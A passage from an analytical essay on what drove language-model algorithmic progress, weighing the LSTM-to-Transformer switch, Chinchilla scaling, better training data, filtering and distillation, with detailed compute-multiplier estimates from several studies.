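| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 220× | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10²² FLOP | 3,200× | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first row agrees well with the experiments. A Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP. At that loss, the latest version of the paper gives a multiplier of 7.9× from the fitted lines and 5.9× from individual training runs.

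The exponent of 0.28 given earlier describes the same two lines in terms of the LSTM's compute, and this choice changes the multiplier a lot. An LSTM would need about 3,200 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. But a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP using about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a multiplier of only about 340. The larger multiplier is the relevant one here because effective compute is the amount an old method would have needed to match a current model.

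Ho and colleagues found a compute multiplier of about 7× that barely grew with scale, but their method made this result almost inevitable. They assumed a constant percentage reduction in loss, which in a power law with a fixed exponent is worth about the same compute multiplier at every scale.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a given budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured large models. Under these laws, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found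 that parameters and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling.

Later studies traced Kaplan's error to using small models, leaving out of the analysis the parameters that store the vocabulary, and keeping the learning-rate warm-up at the start of training the same length at every model size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the change as correcting a single mistake.

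GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, shows how much compute the mistake could waste. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. In the Chinchilla formula given earlier, its parameter term is 0.06 and its data term is 0.25, so about 80% of the reducible loss comes from having too little data. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have terms of 0.11 and 0.20, which add up to the same total, and training it would take about 2.6 times less compute.

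The saving grows with scale because Kaplan's rule keeps putting most of the extra compute into model size, which reduces the smaller term of the loss. If a developer followed the rule from GPT-3 to a run ten times larger, they would train a model with about 940 billion parameters on about 560 billion tokens, and a balanced model could reach the same loss with 5.2 times less compute. After another tenfold increase, the saving would be a factor of about 12.

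Gundlach and colleagues made a similar calculation without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula is right and that developers divide their compute according to Kaplan's rule. The gap between the two rules narrows and then widens as compute grows, so switching rules does not simply steepen the loss curve. They estimate a gain of 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and in the first version of the paper the gain approached 10× at the compute levels they assume for 2025. The GPT-3 example gives smaller gains at the same compute, probably because the result depends on where one starts applying Kaplan's rule.

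The 3.7× estimate for 2023 is uncontroversial, since Epoch AI credits Chinchilla with 8 to 16 months of progress, or about 2× to 4×. The disagreement with Ho and colleagues is therefore almost entirely about the Transformer.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain by multiplying together the savings measured at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the long-run trend among notable AI models had reached in 2023. They revised the total between versions of the paper, and the whole change comes from the Transformer.

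| Change | First version | Latest version | Share of the latest total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 725× | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 6,930× | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives the older total of 6,930×, as does much of the discussion of the paper.

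The scale-independent figure of 2.6× is roughly the product of two factors. The four improvements missing from the Retro Transformer saved 1.33× when the team tested them together, and the team allows 2× for mixture of experts, based on published studies. Without that 2×, the latest total would be about 1,700×. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern Transformer give about 3,500× at the same compute, which is twice as high but a small discrepancy for an extrapolation this long.

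The new total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, compared with 3.2 times smaller in the first version. On a logarithmic scale the reconstruction still covers about four-fifths of the gain, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small improvements account for the rest. If data contributed 3× and tokenizers 1.6×, as they estimated from the literature in the first version, the total would be about 16,000×. But Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed texts, which mostly misses gains from better data, so it is unclear how much of the 22,000× gain comes from better data.

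The two totals also cover different periods of progress. Ho and colleagues' figure covers 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues compare it with gains since 2012. If the compute needed halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the total gain would be over 90,000×. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM uses an architecture that was available in 2012 but settings from 2017, so it already includes some of the progress made between those years. Both differences suggest that the reconstruction leaves more than a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

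The result also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is the level of a trend across many models. The largest runs used far more. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024, where the fitted lines would give a multiplier of roughly 44,000×, twice Ho and colleagues' total. Because the reconstruction can give values well below or well above 22,000× within the range of real training budgets, it cannot confirm that number very precisely. It does show that two changes are enough to produce a gain of that order, if the fitted lines stay straight.

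### The rate depends on the reference model

Gundlach and colleagues show how the choice of baseline affects measured growth, using a series of mixture-of-experts models that share one recipe and use 4.2× more compute each year. The models' compute multiplier would grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at 2× when measured against ordinary dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

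If the reference model is a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule, the growth rate starts low, where the two rules recommend similar models, and rises as their recommendations diverge. So the same series of models can show exponential progress, accelerating progress or no progress, depending on the reference model.

This is a more serious problem for forecasters than the usual warning that trends may end. Someone could keep measuring progress against a 2012 LSTM, find a steady exponential every year, and still not learn whether next year's recipe will be better than this year's, which is the only question that matters to a developer who already uses Transformers.

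Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates how much of the measured gain depends on growing budgets. Using the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025, it compares a gain of 21,400× with growing compute, where efficiency doubles about every 7 months, to a gain of 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where efficiency doubles about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155× comes from the Transformer, which a developer can adopt only once, so efficiency would improve far more slowly after the switch.

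The 0% figure relies on the assumption that mixture of experts saves 2× at every scale. Forethought cites later studies in which the saving is larger and grows with compute. A commenter on *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a forum post that introduced the paper, estimates 3× to 6× from another study. If they are right, the series would show some growth against dense Transformers too, and mixture of experts would be a third scale-dependent change. That would weaken the claim that two changes explain nearly everything but support the broader claim that a few changes explain most of the gain and that the gain depends on scale.

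### How much the extrapolation can bear

The main weakness of the reconstruction is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says the first version involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

For the LSTM the distance is even greater. Its runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but it would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10²², so the calculation extends the LSTM's line by more than eight orders of magnitude. The first version describes fitting the power laws only to points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, which leaves less than one order of magnitude of LSTM results to extrapolate from.

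Small errors in the slopes cause very large errors in the multiplier over this distance. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, with everything else unchanged, the multiplier at 10²² FLOP would be about 840× instead of 3,200×. If it were 0.062, the multiplier would be about 15,000×. An error of 0.005 in an exponent is hard to rule out with models this small.

Gundlach and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis supports a similar conclusion. It gives a range of 485× to 35,860×, which widens to between 17× and 2.16 million× if the lines are anchored differently. The narrower range includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, but also values that would leave most of that gain unexplained. The bottom of the wider range is about what the fitted lines give at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it would mean that the Transformer's advantage hardly grows. The top would mean that the Transformer alone gained far more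 than anyone has measured for the whole field. The central figure of 3,360× is therefore one plausible value among many, and the evidence that the advantage grows is much better than the evidence for how much it grows.

Power laws fitted to small language models have misled researchers before. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it was based on small models and partly because it left out vocabulary parameters. Gundlach and colleagues count all parameters, but vocabulary makes up almost all of the parameters in their smallest models. A table with 32 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens has 1.6 million entries, which is nearly the size of the whole model. The share of parameters that processes text changes quickly as such models grow, so a slope measured on them may not hold at a billion parameters.

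Other studies have also measured the Transformer's exponent. Porian and colleagues, in a study of compute-optimal scaling, found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, a range that includes Gundlach and colleagues' 0.093. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. An exponent therefore depends on the data and vocabulary as well as the architecture, and the only LSTM exponent in the calculation comes from one combination of data and vocabulary. The LSTM's exponent might also rise on Hoffmann and colleagues' text, so the higher figure does not mean that the Transformer's advantage is larger than Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

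The LSTM's slope has almost no outside support, because researchers largely stopped scaling LSTMs when the Transformer arrived. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, provide an independent check at an intermediate scale. They estimate the gain from the LSTM to the Transformer at 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fitted lines give about 220× for the modern Transformer at that scale, or about 165× after removing the 1.33× from later improvements. Sanderson's estimate is three to eight times lower than 165×, but still well above the 6× to 8× measured in the smallest runs. This is a reason to think that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but perhaps more slowly than the extrapolation suggests.

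### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

An LSTM without good settings at larger sizes would have a flatter line, which would make the Transformer's advantage appear to grow faster than it does. There are several reasons to suspect this. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and still made the Kaplan mistake, and nobody has put comparable effort into training LSTMs on web-scale text. The settings from Melis and colleagues were for much smaller data sets, and one of them, dropout, turned out to be badly wrong for the new task. Others might be wrong too, such as the limit on how far back the corrections to the LSTM reach during training. They reach back only 32 tokens in texts of 128, which may make it harder for the network to learn longer connections.

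Gundlach and colleagues reply that they gave every architecture the same tuning budget. They kept a single layer because it did noticeably better than two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tested, and because earlier researchers had recommended it for networks of this kind. They add that their experiments are only slightly smaller than those in the original papers on many of these methods, and that their results agree well with those of Melis and Porian.

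These are good answers for the sizes the team tested, but they do not rule out better settings at larger sizes. The team says that undiscovered settings, which it calls "golden" hyperparameters, could shrink the measured gaps or even change the slopes. It points out that researchers long believed SGD, a simple training method, was much worse for Transformers than Adam, the method most developers use, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly close the gap. The team says a thorough search at every scale would be too expensive. Ho adds that he understands from speaking with Gundlach that the project used small models because it had little compute.

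Even if the LSTM was poorly tuned, the Transformer saved developers in 2017 the measured amount, because they did not have perfect LSTM settings either. But the argument here is about how the saving grows in runs that nobody made with LSTMs, and for those runs the right comparison is the best possible LSTM. If a better LSTM existed, developers limited to that architecture and working with 2023 budgets would presumably have found some of the improvements.

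### Progress after 2023

The reconstruction ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, improved capabilities by another route, and cite an Epoch AI estimate that the shift to these models was worth about 10× in pre-training compute. A single 10× gain would fit the view that progress comes in a few large steps, but nobody has measured whether its value depends on scale in the same way. Forethought thinks it probably does, because reinforcement learning works poorly on models that rarely get an answer right, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

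Ho, writing in early 2026, objects that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The Transformer's advantage grows only when compute does, so it cannot explain those gains, and he thinks better data probably can. His estimate of 10× a year is also far above the reconstruction's average of about 2.1× a year over the eleven years to 2023, partly because his figure includes post-training and refers to a later period.

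Work from the same MIT group suggests that scale still mattered a great deal after 2023. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a statistical study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, in which scale alone explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Away from the frontier, algorithms and companies' private techniques mattered considerably more. These results fit the idea that large budgets drive frontier progress, but they do not test whether the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing, because nearly all language models from those years are Transformers.

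Two changes in about a decade are also too few to estimate how often such changes occur. One commenter on the forum post took this as a reason to expect surprises, since nobody can say what a third change would do. Another replied that no other software improvement had been very large, so progress without more compute would probably be slow. The experiments are consistent with both views. A third change might go unnoticed for some time. The Transformer was only about 6× better than the LSTM in the smallest runs, and a new method that improves faster with more compute could look no better than the old one at the small scale where researchers first try it.

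## The view that better training data accounts for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues credit changes to the architecture and to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. The text itself has also changed a great deal since GPT-2, and Ho calls Beren Millidge's August 2025 essay the best argument that better data explain most of the gain. Millidge says his experience in the field makes him fairly sure of this, but he offers little detailed evidence.

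Millidge would divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and attribute much of the progress that compute does not explain to data. He can name few algorithmic changes that have had a large effect in recent years. The main ones are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an added training stage between pre-training and post-training, and both depend heavily on having the right data. He considers others, such as the new Muon optimiser, minor by comparison.

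Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). The two have almost the same architecture and training method, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge thinks matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute. But Qwen3 also trained on more text, which takes more compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

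Millidge also imagines a model as large as GPT-4 but trained on the kind of text used for GPT-3, with the dataset enlarged as needed. He expects it would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody has released such a model, so observers can easily mistake the effect of better data for the effect of scale.

He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in average intelligence test scores during the twentieth century, which many psychologists attribute partly to schooling and familiarity with tests. Newer models are trained on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages and probably contains more information about old forum posts and the history of internet spam, which nobody tests for. In this view, the newer data are better for the tasks people care about and may be worse for others.

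Developers' spending on data also suggests that they consider it valuable. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-written examples and labels, each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. He thinks this spending may be growing as fast as spending on compute but does not have the figures to show it. The revenue estimates do not give a compute multiplier, and much of the data is for post-training.

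Millidge's claim is also about a different quantity from the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. Their estimate comes from perplexity, which benefits little from better data. If Millidge is right, data would add to their 22,000× on benchmarks and explain little of it. Ho and colleagues did find that most of the progress in their fit came from more efficient use of data rather than of parameters, but Ho regards this as weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

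Millidge proposed an experiment to settle the question. Researchers would fix compute, train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, and see whether the change in recipe or the change in data mattered more. He said he would bet heavily on the data.

### How developers improve training data

Most pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam, menus and repeated boilerplate. *DataComp-LM* (2024) shows how much careful processing can help. It kept the training recipe fixed at each scale, varied only the data, and scored the models on 22 benchmark tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer is correct.

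Developers first extract readable text from a page's code. With the same later filtering, models trained on text from either of two careful extraction programs scored about 24, while models trained on the text that Common Crawl supplies scored 20.7. Developers then remove duplicate and nearly duplicate pages so that the model does not use compute to memorise the same text. The study's two deduplication methods gave almost identical results.

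The next step, classifier filtering, made the largest difference. The team trained a small classifier to distinguish examples of good text from random web pages, and kept the tenth of pages that it scored highest. The benchmark score rose to 41.0 when the good examples were instructions with answers and forum posts that explain things simply. The best alternative, a mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, reached 37.5. This supports Millidge's idea that "quality" partly means resemblance to the tasks in the benchmarks. Removing text that overlapped with two of the benchmarks did not lower the scores, so the gain probably did not come from memorised answers.

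Developers also mix in sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. In the same study, adding these sources raised the score of models trained on weakly filtered web text but lowered the score of models trained on the best filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline, from 31.1 to 29.9.

The scores of some larger models allow a rough estimate of the compute multiplier from data:

| Model or corpus | Parameters | Training tokens | Score on the 22 tasks | MMLU |
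|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline plus code and mathematics | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 |

The smaller DCLM model roughly matched Llama 2 with one-seventh of the compute, and the larger one came close to Llama 3 with about 6.6 times less compute. Each pair of models has a similar architecture, so most of the difference probably comes from data. But the team chose its filters partly by how well they did on these 22 tasks, which inflates the result. On a wider set of 53 tasks, the smaller DCLM model scored 31.8 and Llama 2 scored 34.1.

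*OLMo 1.7–7B*, a 2024 announcement from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, reports another large gain. The model scored 24 points higher on MMLU than the institute's earlier model of the same size, after training on more varied sources with more precise filtering. A new release can include other changes too, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the data.

The methods described so far select from existing text, but developers can also create new text. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a messy web page as a clear article or as questions and answers. For other synthetic data, a model writes the whole text from a topic or a problem. Distillation also relies on model-written text.

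### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Han published an expanded version of the experiment Millidge had suggested. They chose one published training recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, and differ in their optimisers, activation functions, normalisation and other details. The first corpus is OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model's performance.

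Patel and Han trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs for each point on their scaling curves. At each budget they varied the number of parameters, and thus the amount of text, and used the loss on held-out text to find the best balance. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and could see up to 2,048 tokens at a time. They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They measured performance with OLMES, the set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

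| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe only | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Corpus only | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Both together | 1.57× | about 15× |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from models, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains.

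The joint gain in the last row, 1.57× a year, is surprisingly small. It comes to about 15× over six years, whereas independent improvements would give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. Patel and Han say they calculated the joint figure directly instead of multiplying, but they do not explain why it is a third of the product. They also conclude that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because a regression with a fixed effect for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores among the 49 combinations.

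These findings are compatible because effects can add up in benchmark scores without their compute savings multiplying. The savings would multiply if scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination. One possible reason for the shortfall is that newer recipes help less in small runs. With better data alone, a run of about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP can match the 2019 combination at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the new recipe may save little more at that smaller scale. Benchmark noise could also contribute.

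Because of the shortfall, the share of the gain credited to data depends on which change is made first. Starting with the new corpus gives 12× from data and another 1.25× from the recipe, so data's share is about 92%. Starting with the new recipe gives 3.7× from the recipe and about 4× from data, so data's share is about 52%. The average is 72%. Data have the larger share in both orders, but how much larger is uncertain.

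The joint rate is also well below the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, and Patel and Han offer reasons why. Some changes may help only in larger training runs or with longer texts. Others save compute when the model is used, which the experiment does not measure. Patel and Han also left out improvements to tokenizers, synthetic data and text written by experts. Their choice of recipes, corpora and benchmark affects the numbers too.

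Patel and Han's experiment excludes the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. The 2019 and 2025 recipes both use Transformers, so the switch from the LSTM is not part of the measured gain. Patel and Han also found the best balance of parameters and data for every recipe, which removes the gain from the Chinchilla correction. Their 3.7× for recipes is therefore better compared with the scale-independent changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, which saved less than 10× in total and mostly less than 2× each. Architecture and scaling may have produced most of the gain up to 2022, and data most of it since.

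### How far the result generalises

The benchmarks probably favour newer corpora, because recent filters select educational prose that resembles the questions in OLMES. One reader objected that Patel and Han should have compared perplexity instead, as researchers usually do with pre-trained models. But perplexity depends on the choice of test text, and text from pages linked on Reddit would favour OpenWebText. No comparison of models trained on different texts is neutral, so a compute multiplier for data always applies to a particular set of tasks.

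The 12.0× figure compares only OpenWebText with UltraFineWeb, so choosing different corpora for the years between would not change it. The Pile's low score only makes progress in data look uneven from year to year. The result depends more on the choice of the first and last corpus. OpenWebText is a reasonable starting point because GPT-2 trained mostly on similar text.

Tuning could affect the recipes more. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates but could not search all the other settings, and they expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger than their error bars. For OLMo 2, they used the learning rates Ai2 had published for small models, which may have given it an advantage.

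The most serious limitation is scale. Patel and Han's largest runs use 10¹⁹ FLOP, which at 20 tokens per parameter trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. GPT-3 used about 32,000 times more compute. Differences between recipes may be hard to see in such small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can almost disappear even at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, nearly 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, if researchers tune every model carefully. It also argues that stronger data make architectures easier to compare, because models can learn more skills within the same budget. If so, recipes and data interact more than the 88% figure suggests.

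The experiment's scale could also make the measured gain from data too small or too large. Training with more than about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would require repeating OpenWebText. The experiment stays just below this point, so it does not capture the benefit of having much more text. But careful selection may help a small model more than a large one, as Patel and Han acknowledge, because a small model has little capacity for irrelevant material.

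### Filtering in larger training runs

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. The researchers took random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the raw and filtered versions. They varied the model size and the number of passes through the text, then compared the lowest loss reached with each version, regardless of how much compute it took.

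On the smallest sample, they tried five filters. The loosest kept about half of the text and the strictest, from DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. A model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the filtered versions than on the raw text, with no sign of this changing.

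Mohri and colleagues also added pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions than without them. Shuffled pages still contain some information, since a page that mentions France will often also mention Paris. Small models did worse with the extra pages, probably because they lack the capacity to keep useful and useless text apart. Mohri and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple linear model, which can learn every kind of text without interference only if it is large enough.

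The advantage of filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows, if the supply of text stays fixed. Forethought cites this result as a sign that some improvements help less at larger scales. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, seems to grow with scale.

Frontier developers do not yet train with enough compute for raw text to outperform filtered text. As the sample grew, raw text needed disproportionately more training to overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version that kept 13% of the tokens. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in the *DataComp-LM* collection. They predict that raw text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, compared with about 5 × 10²⁶ for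 the largest pre-training runs at the time. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would still be too small.

The prediction extrapolates the trend over another nine orders of magnitude of compute, since ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample take a one-billion-parameter model about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both rely on the same small experiments, which used ordinary dense Transformers without mixture of experts, post-training or synthetic data. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but the date when filtering stops helping is very uncertain.

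Filtering still works at moderate scale. *TBDFiltering* (2026) tested a new filter by training Google's Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens. Models trained on the filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample. But no public study repeats Patel and Han's comparison near frontier scale. Even *DataDecide* (2025), which trained models on 25 corpora to see how well small models predict the best corpus for larger ones, stopped at one billion parameters.

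Strict filters also become impractical in the largest runs because they leave too little text. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter would need about 41 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, and RefinedWeb's rules would leave roughly 31 trillion of the full collection. Repeating text helps, but the returns diminish after about four passes. Developers with large budgets therefore probably use looser filters than those behind Patel and Han's best corpus. That would lower the gain from data selection in the largest runs, so the 12× gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not hold there.

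### Distillation and hidden compute

Distillation can produce much larger apparent gains than filtering. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, which looks like a compute multiplier of more than 30×.

The multiplier leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If training BERT took 100 units and training DistilBERT took 3, a developer without a teacher would need 103 units to produce DistilBERT, which is more than BERT alone took. A developer who already had BERT, or could buy access to a similar model, would need only 3. If one teacher served ten such students, each student would take 13 units including its share of the teacher's compute, a nearly 8× reduction from BERT. Estimates based on published training compute usually count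 only the student.

Synthetic data causes the same problem. A model that trains on textbooks and exercises written by a larger model benefits from compute that does not appear in its own total. Microsoft's Phi series, which relies heavily on such text, is one of Millidge's examples of progress at a fixed size. In the *DataComp-LM* comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 69.9 on MMLU, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

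*The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) compares several ways of choosing which of a teacher model's worked solutions to train a student model on. Developers can keep only the solutions that reach the correct answer, keep the problems that the student gets wrong, or ask another model to judge each solution. These methods make the student's training more efficient, but checking solutions and generating the ones that are rejected also use compute, which the student's training compute doesn't include.

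Ho thinks distillation and synthetic data are the strongest part of Millidge's argument, since several such improvements could account for orders of magnitude of the gain. He is not fully convinced, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. But excluding them completely is difficult, because developers often do not disclose how they made their data. Ho thinks there is some chance that even o3, one of OpenAI's most capable models in 2025, learned partly from GPT-4.5.

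Distillation helps explain why capable models have also become cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that the efficiency of running models improves by about 3× a year, excluding gains from cheaper hardware, and attributes most of this to distillation into small "mini" models. One commenter objected that distillation should lower prices only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a better teacher produces a better model of the same size, say 50 billion parameters. Each generation of large models can therefore produce a better small model, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling as long as the large models keep improving. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size.

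Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses the same mechanism to explain why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's outputs through its public interface, but not its training settings. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those settings were the main source of progress. This is suggestive, but developers also copy one another's published methods, and Ho points out that distillation does not explain all of the catching up.

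### The supply of text

If most progress comes from data, the supply of data could limit it. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet contains 200 to 500 trillion tokens of usable text. Under Chinchilla scaling, the tokens in a balanced run grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4× a year, the text needed doubles each year. Starting from the 41 trillion tokens above, a developer would need 200 trillion after a little over two years and 500 trillion after about three and a half. Developers would reach the limit sooner if they filtered the text or, as is common, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and later if they repeated text or used private data.

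Larger models cannot make up for much missing text. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula is about 0.82 times the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 with no increase in loss. The data term shrinks as the number of tokens to the power 0.28, so the same loss would require 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text. Patel's essay gives this result as roughly a factor of ten.

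Better selection has a limit too, because a developer can improve a fixed collection only so far, and Patel and Han note that most of their corpora are different selections from the same Common Crawl. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from standard pre-training corpora while answering questions. This raised MMLU scores about as much as 5× more pre-training compute, so the models had evidently still not absorbed everything useful in those corpora. But the lookups require extra computation for each answer, and the result does not show that better pre-training could achieve the same gain.

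Synthetic data is the obvious way around the limit. One commenter on Millidge's essay argued that developers in some sense ran out of web text a while ago, and that progress continued because they generated more text themselves. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They call its effectiveness a crucial open question, but say they have no active reason to expect it to fail. Mohri and colleagues think its effect depends on what low-quality web text contributes. If that text contains useful information that models can eventually learn, synthetic data would mostly delay the point where training on raw text works better. If it mainly keeps models from memorising their training text, synthetic data might replace the low-quality text entirely.

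Reinforcement learning can partly overcome the limit that a teacher sets, and Patel's essay describes it as a kind of synthetic data generation. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the model learns from the correct ones. This can produce better examples than the model would usually write, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and it uses compute on all the failed attempts. Progress from such data would therefore also depend on growth in compute, a dependence that a count of algorithms or web pages would not show.

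## The view that progress is a mixture of bounded gains and changes that are not efficiency

Data, architecture and scaling rules have each produced part of the gain, and Byrnes thinks forecasters are wrong to combine such different changes into one exponential. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts the changes in language models since 2018 into five categories. Some changes save training compute, but he expects most of those savings to reach a limit. Others let models handle longer texts or new kinds of task, and he does not think "efficiency" describes them well.

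Byrnes, who admits that he has never trained a language model, wrote the post quickly and asked readers to correct him. Several did, and he revised it heavily in February 2026.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Optimisers, mixture of experts | Under 10× since 2018, besides the Transformer and Chinchilla |
| Long context | Attention that needs less memory | Probably important, no figure |
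| System optimisation | FlashAttention, lower-precision numbers | Perhaps 3× to 20× on fixed hardware, then a ceiling |
| Training data | Expert-written text, distillation | Important on benchmarks, no general figure |
| Other changes | Preference training, reasoning, tools, images | Not an efficiency gain |

Byrnes gets the 10× for the core learning method by multiplying rough guesses. He allows about 3× for mixture of experts, at most 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for everything they did not test. His first estimate was 3× to 5×, and he raised it after commenters named techniques he had missed, so it might well rise again. But it would have to rise a long way to support the view that progress is a steady exponential, because 10× over eight years is about 1.33× a year, and even 100× would be only 1.8× a year.

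The longest reply to Byrnes is a comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. The commenter counts more than 40 innovations and lists many from recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team never tested. A member of the team replied that their study stops in mid-2023 and that most of the listed innovations are newer.

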